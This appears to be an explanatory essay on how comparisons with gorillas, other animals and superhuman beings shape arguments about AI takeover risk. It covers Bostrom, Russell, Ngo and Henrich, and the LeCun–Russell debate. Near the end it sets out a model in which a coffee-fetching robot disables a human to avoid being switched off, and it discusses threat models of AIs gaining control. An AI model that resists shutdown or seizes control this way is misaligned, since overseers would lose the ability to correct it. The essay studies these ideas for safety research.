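# Comparing advanced AI to other species, children and superhuman beings, and how the comparisons affect judgments of risk

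## How an analogy carries a conclusion from one thing to another

Comparisons with other species, with children and with superhuman beings are common in arguments about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous. One of the best known concerns gorillas. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival depends mostly on how much forest people clear, whether they hunt and whether they pay for reserves. Humans might one day depend in the same way on the actions of a more intelligent machine. The Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), a short summary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, makes this comparison and argues that humans owe their dominant position to their brains, since plenty of animals have better muscles and claws, so a machine with a better brain than ours could become very powerful too.

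A superintelligence is a possible AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, so a program that only beats everyone at chess does not qualify. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Existential risk is the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control of its future. Gorillas illustrate the second possibility better than the first, because they still exist but have very little control over whether they survive.

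The source of an analogy is the familiar thing it starts from, here gorillas living under humans. Psychologists often call this the "base", and *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) treats the two words as equivalent. The target is the thing the speaker wants to explain, here humans living under an AI. A disanalogy is a difference between source and target that weakens the conclusion carried over. That gorillas have fur and computers do not is no disanalogy, because fur does not affect who controls whom. A better candidate is that humans "get to make the first move", as the Oxford Martin School's text goes on to point out. People would design and train the first superintelligence, whereas gorillas played no part in producing humans.

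The philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out analogies in two columns, a layout that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* adopts. For the gorillas it looks like this:

| | Source: gorillas under humans | Target: humans under an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Humans are more intelligent than gorillas | The AI is more intelligent than humans (an assumption) |
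| Cause | Greater intelligence gave humans control | Greater intelligence would give the AI control |
| Difference | Gorillas did not make humans | Humans make the AI |
| Conclusion | The fate of gorillas depends on humans | The fate of humans would depend on the AI |

Most people who hear the comparison check it across the rows, by asking how alike the two sides are. Hesse thought the links down each column mattered at least as much. The important link here is in the left column, where the question is whether greater intelligence or something else gave humans control over gorillas.

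### The form of the argument

In an argument by analogy, B has feature C, and A resembles B in the respects that produce C, so A probably has C. In the argument above, B is the position of gorillas under humans, A is the position of humans under a superintelligence, and C is dependence on the more intelligent party. The word "probably" is necessary because the conclusion goes beyond the premises and can be false even when they are all true.

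If the words "in the respects that produce C" are dropped, which is easy to do, the form allows absurd conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Everything bears the relation to itself, the relation holds in both directions, and it passes along a chain. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but nobody infers that congruent line segments do, because the similarity, though real, has no bearing on that conclusion.

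Counting similarities and subtracting differences therefore won't work as a test, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has formulated an acceptable general rule for valid inference by analogy. Philosophers have instead proposed conditions. Hesse required that the feature carried over be causally connected to the features the source and target share, and that the target not be already known to lack an essential property or cause found in the source. The "first move" could violate her second condition. If humans control gorillas only because gorillas never had the chance to shape humans while humans were still weak, then the target lacks an essential part of the source and the argument fails. If humans would have gained control anyway, the difference matters much less.

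Hesse's demand for a known cause may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, among them its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the laboratory fluid, so he guessed that it would attract lightning as well. He knew of no cause connecting the twelve properties to this one, but the strong pattern of agreement gave his guess some support, and in his next sentence he called for an experiment to test it. An analogy with a superintelligence can't currently be tested this way because no superintelligence exists, and if the worry about superintelligence is right, the experiment would be dangerous.

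Saying that a conclusion is "probably" true can also mean more than one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which a claim can be plausible. It may have some degree of probability, or it may have passed a first screening and deserve investigation. Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that the other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. The logician Susan Stebbing found this suggestive, given how little Reid concluded from it. John Stuart Mill was unimpressed, given how little anyone knew about the planets. Both reactions seem reasonable, and someone could react either way to the comparison with gorillas. That comparison needs to provide very little support for the claim that a more intelligent machine might end up in control, so we should look into it, but a great deal for the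 claim that such a machine will most likely end up in control. Listeners can easily think a speaker has justified the stronger claim when they have justified only the weaker one.

### Relations carry over, surface likeness does not

While philosophers have mostly asked when an analogy makes a good argument, the psychologist Dedre Gentner asked how people understand one. Her *Structure-Mapping* (1983) divides what people know about a thing into attributes, which belong to one object (the sun is yellow), and relations, which hold between objects (the planet revolves around the sun). On her account, people interpret an analogy by matching up the objects, discarding the attributes, and trying to keep the relations. A battery can therefore be like a reservoir despite differing in size, shape and substance, because both store energy and release it to power something else.

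Not all relations carry over either. Gentner's main example is the old model of the atom as a small solar system, with the nucleus as the sun and the electron as a planet. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planet, but people carry over only the first relation. Gentner's explanation is that mass belongs to a connected system of relations. The sun and planet attract each other with a force F = Gmm′/R², where G is a constant, m and m′ are the two masses and R is the distance between them. Each body's acceleration is that force divided by its own mass, so the lighter body accelerates more and orbits the heavier one. Changing one of these quantities changes others, but changing the temperature affects none of them. In the atom, an electrical force replaces gravity and the rest of the pattern stays the same. Gentner called the preference for such connected sets of relations the systematicity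 principle. Relations between relations, especially causal ones, hold each set together.

Her theory fits the gorilla comparison well. The analogy leaves out fur, forests and body size, and keeps two relations, "more intelligent than" and "decides the fate of", along with a causal claim that joins them. Without the causal claim, the comparison would be only a pair of separate facts about apes and computers, so that claim is the best place to challenge it.

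However, the theory describes only what people find natural to carry over, which may be false. The solar-system atom has the tight structure that Gentner described, but physicists abandoned it because electrons do not travel around the nucleus in planetary orbits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case from the nineteenth century, when some physicists treated atoms as if they were tuning forks and spent years looking for musical patterns in the light that atoms give off, until quantum theory supplied an entirely different explanation. A neat causal story makes an analogy satisfying whether or not the story is true of the target. For this reason, *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) treats evaluation as a separate step after the mapping, in which someone checks that the inferences are consistent with what is already known about the target.

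People are also poor at finding the analogies that would help them most. Gentner describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino, who gave participants a situation that matched the plot of a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, and asked them to make a persuasive case by analogy. 70% used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, but only 30% did when just the underlying relations matched. Experts do better in their own field, but few people are experts on superintelligence, so how easily a comparison comes to mind is weak evidence that the causes match. A chatbot that writes fluent, friendly English resembles a person on the surface far more than it resembles a gorilla or a god, and that alone will make some comparisons feel more apt than they are.

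### Explaining, picturing and proving

A speaker can use gorillas to explain how one species can come to depend on another that bears it no ill will. The example is useful because many people assume that a machine could endanger them only if it hated them. The comparison needs no evidence about AI to explain this, and a fable would work as well.

A speaker can also use these comparisons to give a picture. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Bostrom, mentions that he sometimes compares the paths of people and gorillas, with one species dominating the planet and the other close to annihilation. This conveys more than the idea that gorillas depend on humans, since they could depend on us and still live well in guarded parks. In the same passage, Bostrom likens humanity to small children playing with a bomb. That image expresses how worried he is and how unready he thinks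 we are, rather than a finding about children or bombs.

The speaker can also use the gorillas as evidence for a prediction about AI. Critics of AI analogies mostly object to this use, which, unlike the others, requires a full analysis of causes and disanalogies.

The same words can serve as an explanation or as proof. In the Oxford Martin School's text, a superintelligence "could" become very powerful, and in the next sentence, which compares us to gorillas, our fate "would" come to depend on what the machine does. Read carefully, the "would" applies only if the machine has become powerful, and the gorillas merely illustrate what depending on it would be like. A quick reader can instead take what happened to the gorillas as evidence that the same will happen to us, and so move from "could" to "would". I suspect most readers do this.

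That reading does rest on an argument, because the text names a cause, the superior human brain. But the argument then depends on the evidence for that causal claim, and the gorillas are one instance of it. A writer for The Next Web, discussing the views of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, reaches a conclusion with even less argument. The writer says that humans used their minds to take control of the world, so one can "only imagine" what follows when AI overtakes us. Russell asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy, and the writer replies "Probably not", given how much attention the problem of controlling AI currently gets. The point about attention is a separate argument and may well be a good one. But by then the appeal to human history has already set the reader's expectations, and the writer hasn't asked whether the same cause would operate with AI.

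### Butler and Turing

On 13 June 1863, four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". The letter describes machines as a new kingdom of life, following the vegetable and animal kingdoms. Usefulness to humans determines which kinds of machine get made again, as natural selection determines which kinds of plants and animals survive. Butler pointed to the pocket watch, descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and supposed that it might one day drive clocks to extinction. He wrote that people were giving machines more power to regulate themselves every day, and that this power would be to machines what intellect had been to humans. He concluded that man would eventually be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

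Butler then drew a comforting conclusion from the same source. Humans are kind on the whole to their horses, dogs and cattle because they depend on these animals. Machines would be kind to humans for the same reason, since they would need humans to feed them, repair them and build their successors. Much of this is a joke, but Butler includes the weak point in his reasoning. Machines would depend on humans only until they could reproduce without help, and he noticed that machines were already helping to make machines. He ends the letter by demanding the immediate destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun. The Press' *Darwin Among the Machines*, a later article in the newspaper that had printed the letter, ranks the letter as his most notable contribution and traces its ideas into his novel *Erewhon*.

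Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped to found computer science, took up the theme in two talks for BBC radio. The first, *Can digital computers think?*, was broadcast on 15 May 1951. Turing said that if a machine can think, it might think better than we do, and that even if we kept it subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" we should feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this with the prospect of being overtaken by the pig or the rat. People accept that possibility in theory but don't worry about it, because pigs and rats have lived alongside us for a very long time without getting much cleverer. He said the danger from machines, if it came at all, would "almost certainly" come within the next thousand years. Turing thus uses the animals mainly as a contrast, to show that machines could overtake us much sooner than another species would.

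Turing (1951) went further in the other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, which he gave on a discussion programme called *The '51 Society*. He supposed that thinking machines were possible and considered what would follow. He argued that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so they would soon surpass our "feeble powers". He said we should expect them to take control at some stage, and referred his listeners to *Erewhon*, but he did not say what the machines would do with that control.

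Butler and Turing both expected machines to end up in charge, but only Butler had a view on how humans would then be treated. Every comparison between species raises the questions of whether an AI could gain control over humans and whether it would use that control against us. These questions need different evidence, because the first depends on what produces dominance and whether people could prevent it, and the second depends on what the AI wants and what it still needs from people. Even if an AI would not use its control against us, the existential risk would remain. Butler's humans are well fed and well treated, but they have permanently lost control of their future, which is enough to meet the definition of an existential catastrophe.

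## Gorillas and humans: does greater intelligence bring control?

Stuart Russell gave the comparison with gorillas its best-known name, "the gorilla problem", in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping control of advanced AI. Around ten million years ago, he writes, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans. He expects that gorillas would think this had gone very badly if they could comment, because their species now has no future beyond what humans allow. He defines the problem as "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

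Russell thinks the gorilla problem may have a good answer, but he doubts that the answer is to stop building machines more intelligent than humans. He argues that human-level AI would be worth thousands of trillions of dollars, and that nobody knows in advance which ideas and equations to ban. Research on narrow tools, such as programs for medical diagnosis, also tends to produce techniques that work for general AI. He concludes that if only a ban could solve the problem, nobody would solve it, so he looks for a solution in how people build the machines.

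Bostrom's version, published five years earlier, is only about who depends on whom. Later retellings are often blunter. Campanella (2024), for instance, writes that humans developed much bigger brains, which led to "effective world domination".

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, gave the idea a more general form in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Ngo's "second species argument" has four steps. First, people will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans. Second, those AIs will be autonomous agents with large, long-term goals. Third, those goals will by default conflict with what people want, because human desires are complicated and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. Fourth, such AIs would gain control of humanity's future.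 Ngo was most confident that people will build the AIs, next most confident that AIs with conflicting goals would gain control, and least confident that the AIs would have large, long-term goals. The gorilla comparison is evidence only about the step from intelligence to control, not about what an AI would want.

Ngo also separates how likely the argument is to be correct from how seriously people should take it. He borrows Russell's example of humanity receiving a message from space that aliens will land within the next century. The message might be a hoax and the aliens might be friendly, but it would still make sense to put a lot of work into preparing. Ngo warns against taking this reasoning too far, because he thinks that if the chance of catastrophe were much less than 1%, the arguments would probably contain some basic confusion to clear up first.

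### The argument in four lines

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, compiled ten arguments for existential risk from AI and reduced this one to four lines:

1. Humans dominate other animal species mainly because of their superior cognitive and coordination abilities.
2. Therefore, if another "species" appears with abilities superior to those of humans, it will come to dominate humans in the same way.
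3. AI will in effect be a species with abilities superior to those of humans.
4. Therefore AI will dominate humans.

"Species" is a loose word for AI systems, which don't breed and are made by rival companies, but the argument doesn't depend on biology. The meaning of "dominate" matters more. AI Impacts' wiki page *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (existential risk) explains it using land: when humans and other animals want the same land for different purposes, the humans usually get their way. This is a useful test of dominance because it concerns who prevails in a conflict, not who is more numerous or lives better.

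Premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1 as directly as the "therefore" suggests. A spark can be the main cause of a forest fire in August but have no effect there in January, when the trees are wet. Similarly, superior abilities may have put humans in charge only because other conditions were right. Humans had hands and many thousands of years, and no other animal understood what was happening well enough to resist. Ngo adds a "relentless drive to survive and thrive", and he thinks intelligence would have got humans nowhere without it.

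An earlier wording of Ngo's, quoted in *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024), handles this better. He expects much more intelligent entities to end up in control "unless there are reliable and feasible ways to prevent it", and adds that nobody has found any so far. The "unless" clause makes the argument a claim about what happens by default, which people can dispute by proposing a way to keep such entities from taking control. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts also quotes, often uses the species comparison when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk, but he says its logic is far from airtight.

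### One person in a forest

According to Premise 1, humans dominate because of their superior abilities, which most people would take to mean their intelligence. But a clever person alone in a forest in Gabon, with no gun, phone or map, would pose no threat to the gorillas there and would struggle to find enough to eat. Humans decide what happens to that forest because millions of them share weapons, roads, laws and markets that no single person could have invented.

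The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has built a theory of human success on this observation. In the Inquirer's *Our collective brain* (2016), he asks readers to imagine a troop of capuchin monkeys and a team of office colleagues parachuting into a remote African forest with no equipment. The team with the most survivors after a year wins. He suggests that before betting on the humans, readers ask whether they and their colleagues can make a bow or a net, light a fire without matches, or tell which plants are toxic.

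Something like this actually happened in the nineteenth century, when an expedition led by Isaac Strain got into desperate trouble in the forests of the Darien, in Panama. The men arrived with ample supplies and were motivated and fairly cooperative, but they could not work out how to fish or which fruits and seeds were safe to eat. The Cuna people had lived well in the same forests for centuries, and so had howler and spider monkeys. Strain's men had the same kind of brain as the Cuna but lacked what the Cuna had learned from earlier generations.

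This inherited stock is called cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that build up over generations because people learn from one another. In slides from a talk, Henrich (2016) concludes, "It's not our intelligence." He credits accurate copying and sociability, and he argues that larger and better connected populations produce more complex tools. Some of what looks like individual cleverness also comes from culture. Anyone who grew up with screws, levers and pulleys has several engineering ideas to use, and how far people can count depends on the number system they inherit, which for the Oksapmin of New Guinea goes up to 27.

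Darwinian Business' *Collective Brains* (2016), a summary of Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, quotes him crediting human technology and ecological success to "our collective brains operating over generations". His evidence includes studies of traditional tools in Polynesia and Oceania, which link larger, more populous islands to richer tool technology, according to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023). This is a correlation, and larger islands may also offer more materials and trading partners. But differences in brains can't easily explain it, since there is no reason to think people on the small islands had worse brains.

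### Toddlers against apes

An experiment comparing children with apes tested a related question about where human abilities come from. If larger brains make humans better at every kind of thinking, young children should beat apes by a similar margin on every kind of test. If humans instead have a special talent for learning from others, and acquire their other abilities through it, there should be an age before schooling at which children are ahead only on social tests.

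In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. Each participant was tested for three to five hours over several days. The physical tasks involved finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and choosing or using tools. The social tasks involved copying a demonstrated solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do.

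On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees were each right about 68% of the time and the orangutans about 59%. Chimpanzees did better than the children at combining quantities and at using a stick to reach a reward. On the social tasks, the children were right about 74% of the time and both ape species 33 to 36%. These percentages are meaningful only for comparing the species, because a participant could get a third or a half of some tasks right by guessing. A news report, *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007), describes how the apes bit a tube with a reward inside and tried to break it, while the children copied what the experimenter had done.

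The results fit the cultural account well, but the study has limits. The experimenter was human, so only the children were learning from their own species. The children had also been using language for about a year, and the team tested no gorillas. Human adults would beat chimpanzees on physical problems too. The researchers attribute this to skills people absorb from their culture as they grow up, but a single test at two and a half cannot show that.

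Other teams have since given the test to more species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as apes. *The lemur baseline* compared seven species of apes, monkeys and lemurs and found no significant difference between them on the social tasks. Perhaps humans are the only primates with a marked social talent, or perhaps tests run by a human experimenter measure the social skills of other animals poorly.

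Brains still matter. Sanctuary chimpanzees grow up in close contact with humans but don't learn to read or build fences, so a species needs a certain kind of brain before it can accumulate culture. Bostrom had already said much the same in the opening chapter of his book, which is much fuller than the Oxford Martin School's summary. The chapter lists upright posture, opposable thumbs and some fairly small changes in the brain. These changes let humans think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and accumulate information over generations. Farming then made populations larger and denser, so people had more ideas and the ideas spread faster.

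According to Bostrom, human production in early prehistory took about a million years to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC, that took two centuries. The world economy now adds the same amount about every ninety minutes. Human brains can't have changed enough since 5000 BC to explain this, so nearly all of the acceleration since then must come from accumulated knowledge, larger populations and what people built with both.

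Premise 1 therefore holds in an amended form. Humans dominate other species because their brains can accumulate culture and because they have accumulated a great deal of it. The four-line version allows for this because it includes "coordination abilities". The wiki version includes only cognitive abilities, so it is easier to attack.

### Machines can copy and share too

AI systems can copy, pool and accumulate knowledge, in some respects more easily than people can. This is the usual reply to the argument that gorillas are no guide to AI because culture, rather than raw intelligence, put humans in charge. A child needs many years to learn what an engineer knows, but a trained AI system is a large file of numbers, and copying the file copies everything the system has learned. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so they start out with a large share of what humans have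 recorded. In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2020), Russell said that with computers "if you can do it once, you can do it a billion times" at little extra cost. He was talking about autonomous weapons, but the same is true of research or persuasion.

This reply shows that the cultural objection is not a reason for comfort. If Henrich is right about what made humans powerful, a million AI copies that share what they learn are more worrying than a single extremely clever machine that works alone. Ngo already lists coordination and technology alongside intelligence among the things that would let AIs gain control.

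The reply shows that machines could follow the route humans took, but not that they would leave humans behind as humans left gorillas behind. Gorillas could not read human books or buy human tools, whereas people can use much of what AI systems discover, at least while they understand it. As long as that lasts, human knowledge grows along with the machines'. If people stop understanding the discoveries, the comparison with gorillas becomes much closer.

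It is also unclear whether AI systems would pool knowledge for purposes of their own, since different companies build them and different customers give them work. Large-scale human cooperation depends on institutions. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart*, argue that political, legal and scientific institutions can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds". Copies of a single system might need such institutions far less, because they would start with the same training and perhaps the same aims. But they would also share blind spots, so a million copies might try fewer new ideas than a million different people.

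Some knowledge comes only from trying things out in the world. Somebody had to taste the plants of the Darien before anyone could teach others which ones were safe. An AI would need laboratories, factories or fields to gain this kind of knowledge, and at present people own those. That might slow it down, though less so if people gave AI systems free use of them because it was profitable.

### Elephants and beetles

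Premise 2 depends on a general connection between being more intelligent and being in charge. AI Impacts lists the objection that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but haven't clearly dominated them.

In this argument, dominance means power over another species' fate. Elephants are far more intelligent than beetles but have very little of this power over them, so they are a counterexample to the claim that greater intelligence brings control. A herd that strips a woodland may wipe out the beetles that live there, but elephants can't choose to exterminate a kind of beetle or to save one. Beetles far outnumber both elephants and humans, but that isn't the relevant kind of dominance, because nobody fears that AI systems will merely outnumber people.

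Comparing elephants with beetles is an imperfect test of whether intelligence brings control, because they seldom want the same land for different purposes and so have few conflicts for the elephants to win. But ravens also suggest that greater intelligence doesn't necessarily bring control. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found that ravens do about as well as apes on a similar set of tests. A raven's intelligence helps it find food and deal with other ravens, but gives it no control over less intelligent birds.

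Defenders of the argument can reply that intelligence brings control only above a threshold. Extra intelligence makes a species' members slightly better at getting by until the species can accumulate culture. Knowledge then builds up, and the species starts to decide what happens to others. This fits the elephants, ravens and humans, but it also means that the evidence for control above the threshold comes from one species, which had no rival already in charge. A superintelligence would face eight billion people who already run the farms, power stations and armies.

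Humans control some species much better than others. Farmers are far more intelligent than beetles and have pesticides and centuries of agricultural knowledge, yet they still lose crops to beetles every year. Human power is greatest over large animals that breed slowly and live in few places, such as gorillas. Humans are also large and breed slowly, but like beetles they are numerous and live almost everywhere. It is hard to say which of these traits would matter more if an AI tried to control them.

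AI Impacts' wiki page also points out that "cognitive abilities" is too broad a term. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any human, but this gives it no control over people. Ngo's wording, which AI Impacts quotes, largely avoids this problem. He expects AIs to surpass people at "the types of tasks by which we maintain and exert that control". Those presumably include planning, persuasion, engineering and organising large groups, so a machine that excelled only at mathematics would not qualify. This makes the argument more plausible but harder to establish, because it requires showing that AI will surpass humans at those particular tasks. Doubts about whether intelligence forms a single scale make "superior" even harder to define.

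### How gorillas are doing

The fate of actual gorillas is the starting point for these arguments but is rarely examined. There are two species, each with two subspecies, and the subspecies differ enormously in population. Estimates from the 2010s put western lowland gorillas, by far the most common, at somewhat more than 300,000 and falling by a few per cent a year. Fewer than 300 Cross River gorillas live along the border between Nigeria and Cameroon. Estimates for Grauer's gorilla, in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, range from about 4,000 to 7,000. Counts in the late 2010s found just over 1,000 mountain gorillas. The New Yorker's description of gorillas as "at the edge of annihilation" is fair for the Cross River gorilla but a considerable exaggeration for the western lowland gorilla.

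Hunters kill gorillas for meat, mostly illegally, and loggers, miners and farmers clear or break up their forests. Hardly any of these people want gorillas to disappear. The decline is largely a side effect of people feeding their families or making money. Disease is another major cause, and Ebola killed thousands of western lowland gorillas in Gabon and the Republic of the Congo in the 1990s and early 2000s. Humans did not choose these deaths and could do little to prevent them. Bostrom wrote that the fate of gorillas depends more on humans than on gorillas, which can be true even if disease also has a large effect.

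Mountain gorillas, by contrast, have increased in number since the 1980s. In the Virunga volcanoes, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo meet, their population fell to about 250 in the early 1980s. Rangers then guarded them closely, vets treated injured animals, and tourists paid a great deal to see them. By the mid-2010s the population had grown to about 600. In 2018 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved the subspecies from "critically endangered" to "endangered".

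The decline and the recovery both support the claim that the fate of gorillas depends on us, but only the decline supports the claim that we destroy them. People's behaviour changed between 1981 and 2015, but the difference in intelligence between humans and gorillas didn't, so that difference can't explain why the population in the Virungas first shrank and then grew. AI Impacts makes a similar point about colonised countries, most of which eventually became independent.

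The gorilla comparison therefore supports the conclusion that a superintelligence would have power over people, but the gap in intelligence alone doesn't determine how it would use that power. It might treat people as rangers treat mountain gorillas or as loggers treat a forest. Even if it treated people well, they would depend on it, as mountain gorillas depend on humans. The gorillas live in parks whose borders humans drew, and they would be in danger again if the money for rangers ran out.

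Humans also differ in how they treat gorillas, which complicates the comparison. An article from WUNC (2014) describes gorillas' survival as a matter of human goodwill, with some people secretly hunting them and others trying to preserve them. A gorilla's life can depend on whether poachers or rangers reach it first. If many AI systems with different aims came to hold power, people could similarly depend on the outcome of a contest in which they played little part.

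### Gorillas did not train or test humans

The largest difference between the two cases is that gorillas did not design, train or test humans. AI developers choose what a system learns from, reward some behaviour and discourage other behaviour, and can test the system before they release it. If something goes wrong, they can try again with the next version. Gorillas' loss of control therefore does not show how well such precautions work.

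*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* addresses this question with a picture of an orangutan using a stick to get at some juice. The caption asks whether orangutans, given the choice, should have felt safe inventing humans. The obvious answer is no, but an orangutan that could design a human and check the result before releasing it would be far more capable than any real orangutan. The example shows that inventing something doesn't guarantee safety from it. How safe the inventor is depends on what it can foresee and correct.

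Developers may be unable to foresee enough because of how they make modern AI systems. They start with a random system and repeatedly change it towards the behaviour they want, rather than building it part by part as engineers build a bridge. The result may work very well without anyone understanding the mechanisms inside it. AI Impacts counts this as a separate argument for risk. It also gives the objection that people have long used and improved biological products without a deep understanding of how they work, so the lack of understanding is neither new nor always disastrous.

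Russell's main doubt is about the instructions developers give machines. A machine can pursue exactly the goal its developers gave it and still harm them if that goal was wrong. He calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. Even a modest task can involve more choices than anyone will spell out. In the Carnegie Council interview, Russell gave the example of a program that sorts photographs into about 20,000 categories. Since it can mistake any category for any other, there are about 400 million (20,000 × 20,000) possible kinds of mistake. Some matter far more than others, but nobody has written down how bad each one is. Developers therefore commonly told such programs to make as few mistakes as possible, as if all mistakes were equally bad.

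People find and fix these gaps in ordinary systems. A self-driving car told to reach the airport as fast as possible might drive at 180 miles per hour, so its designers add the speed limit, then a rule about braking, and continue until it drives acceptably. They can do this because they have simulators, test drivers and many chances to try again. In *Human Compatible* Russell argues that a superintelligence with global reach would offer "no simulators and no do-overs". People who disagree about the gorilla problem often disagree about whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to much stronger ones. If they do, being the designer gives people an enormous advantage that gorillas never had, but if strong systems fail in ways that weak ones never revealed, people could lose that advantage when they need it most.

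Many people first think of turning the machine off as a precaution. In a 2015 remark that AI Impacts quotes, Bostrom replied that humans have an off switch too, since anyone can be choked, and asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals never used it. He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be much better at this. This is a good argument against a plan that relies on surprising a hostile superintelligence. It is weaker against people who install the switch while the system is still less capable than they are, and who try to train it to accept being switched off.

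Russell wants developers to stop giving machines fixed goals and instead build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would have reason to ask before doing anything drastic. It would also have reason to let people switch it off, because their wanting to would be a sign that it was about to do harm. In an interview, he said that nobody had yet come up with "even a plausible story" about how a less intelligent species could control more intelligent machines forever. He called his approach a step in the right direction but said he did not know whether it was the final solution.

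## What a more capable AI would want: primates, ants, tame animals and evolution

Loggers and park rangers have the same advantage in intelligence over gorillas but treat them in opposite ways. Likewise, how an AI with power over people would treat them depends on what it wants. People argue about what it would want using comparisons with primates that fight for rank, builders who pave over ants, hand-reared tiger cubs, and humans who use contraception although natural selection favoured reproduction.

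### Primates that fight for rank

Many critics of the gorilla argument think it assumes machines would have a motive that only certain animals have. In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our ancestors. Among these often violent primates, intelligence helped individuals rise in the group and leave more offspring. Intelligence by itself does not create a wish to dominate, they argue, any more than horns do. It is a means of reaching goals, and in animals natural selection supplied the goals. AI systems never went through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun see no reason for them to have a survival instinct.

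Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance at all. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance is more closely tied to testosterone than to intelligence. This is a loose observation rather than a study, but the elephants are a good example, since nobody thinks the males fight more because they are cleverer. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, makes the same point when he jokes that women are a highly advanced intelligence that evolved without turning into ruthless conquistadors.

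These examples show that a creature can be intelligent without wanting to dominate, but not that such a creature is safe to have around when it is much more powerful than you. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who agrees with Pinker, concedes in a footnote to his Human Progress essay that women also have an instinct for self-preservation and won't let anyone rewrite their goals. A very powerful machine with only those two traits would be extremely hard to correct, even if it had no interest in ruling anyone.

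### Fetching the coffee

The usual reply to Zador and LeCun is that a machine could resist or harm people without any drive to dominate. It might seek resources or try to stay switched on as instrumental goals, which are goals an agent pursues because they help with almost any other aim. Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to stay switched on because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that machines with very different final aims would tend to adopt the same instrumental goals, which is called instrumental convergence.

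When LeCun shared his article online, Russell answered with a small mathematical model. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange. In Russell's model, a robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the human would switch the robot off with probability p, the robot's expected reward is 1 − p for leaving the human alone and 1 for pressing the button. Pressing is better whenever p is above zero, even though the robot has no hatred, ambition or fear.

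Zador objected that real people retaliate, so attacking them is risky. The model can include this risk as a probability q that an attack gets the robot stopped. Attacking then yields 1 − q, so the robot attacks only when q is smaller than p. A weak robot would leave people alone because it would probably lose. Zador's objection is less reassuring about a superintelligence, because a machine that expects to win has a small q.

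LeCun's main answer was that only an "unbelievably stupid" designer would leave out safeguards, which he compared to building a car without brakes. In the model, a safeguard is a penalty h for harming the human, which reduces the value of attacking to 1 − q − h. If h is at least 1, the robot never attacks. LeCun added that developers could change a machine's objective when problems appeared, and could build other machines solely to stop dangerous ones. He also thought instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones, because otherwise orangutans would try to dominate each other.

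Russell's model proves that this kind of behaviour doesn't require a survival instinct, but it doesn't show how often developers will leave out a penalty that matters. Russell thought they did so all the time, and his example was Facebook, LeCun's employer. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that it stopped because clicks were the wrong objective, and that it had given this objective to a system that reached billions of people. Facebook was able to change the objective afterwards, which supports LeCun's point about correction, but it is harder to say whether people could still change the objective of a system that had reason to stop them.

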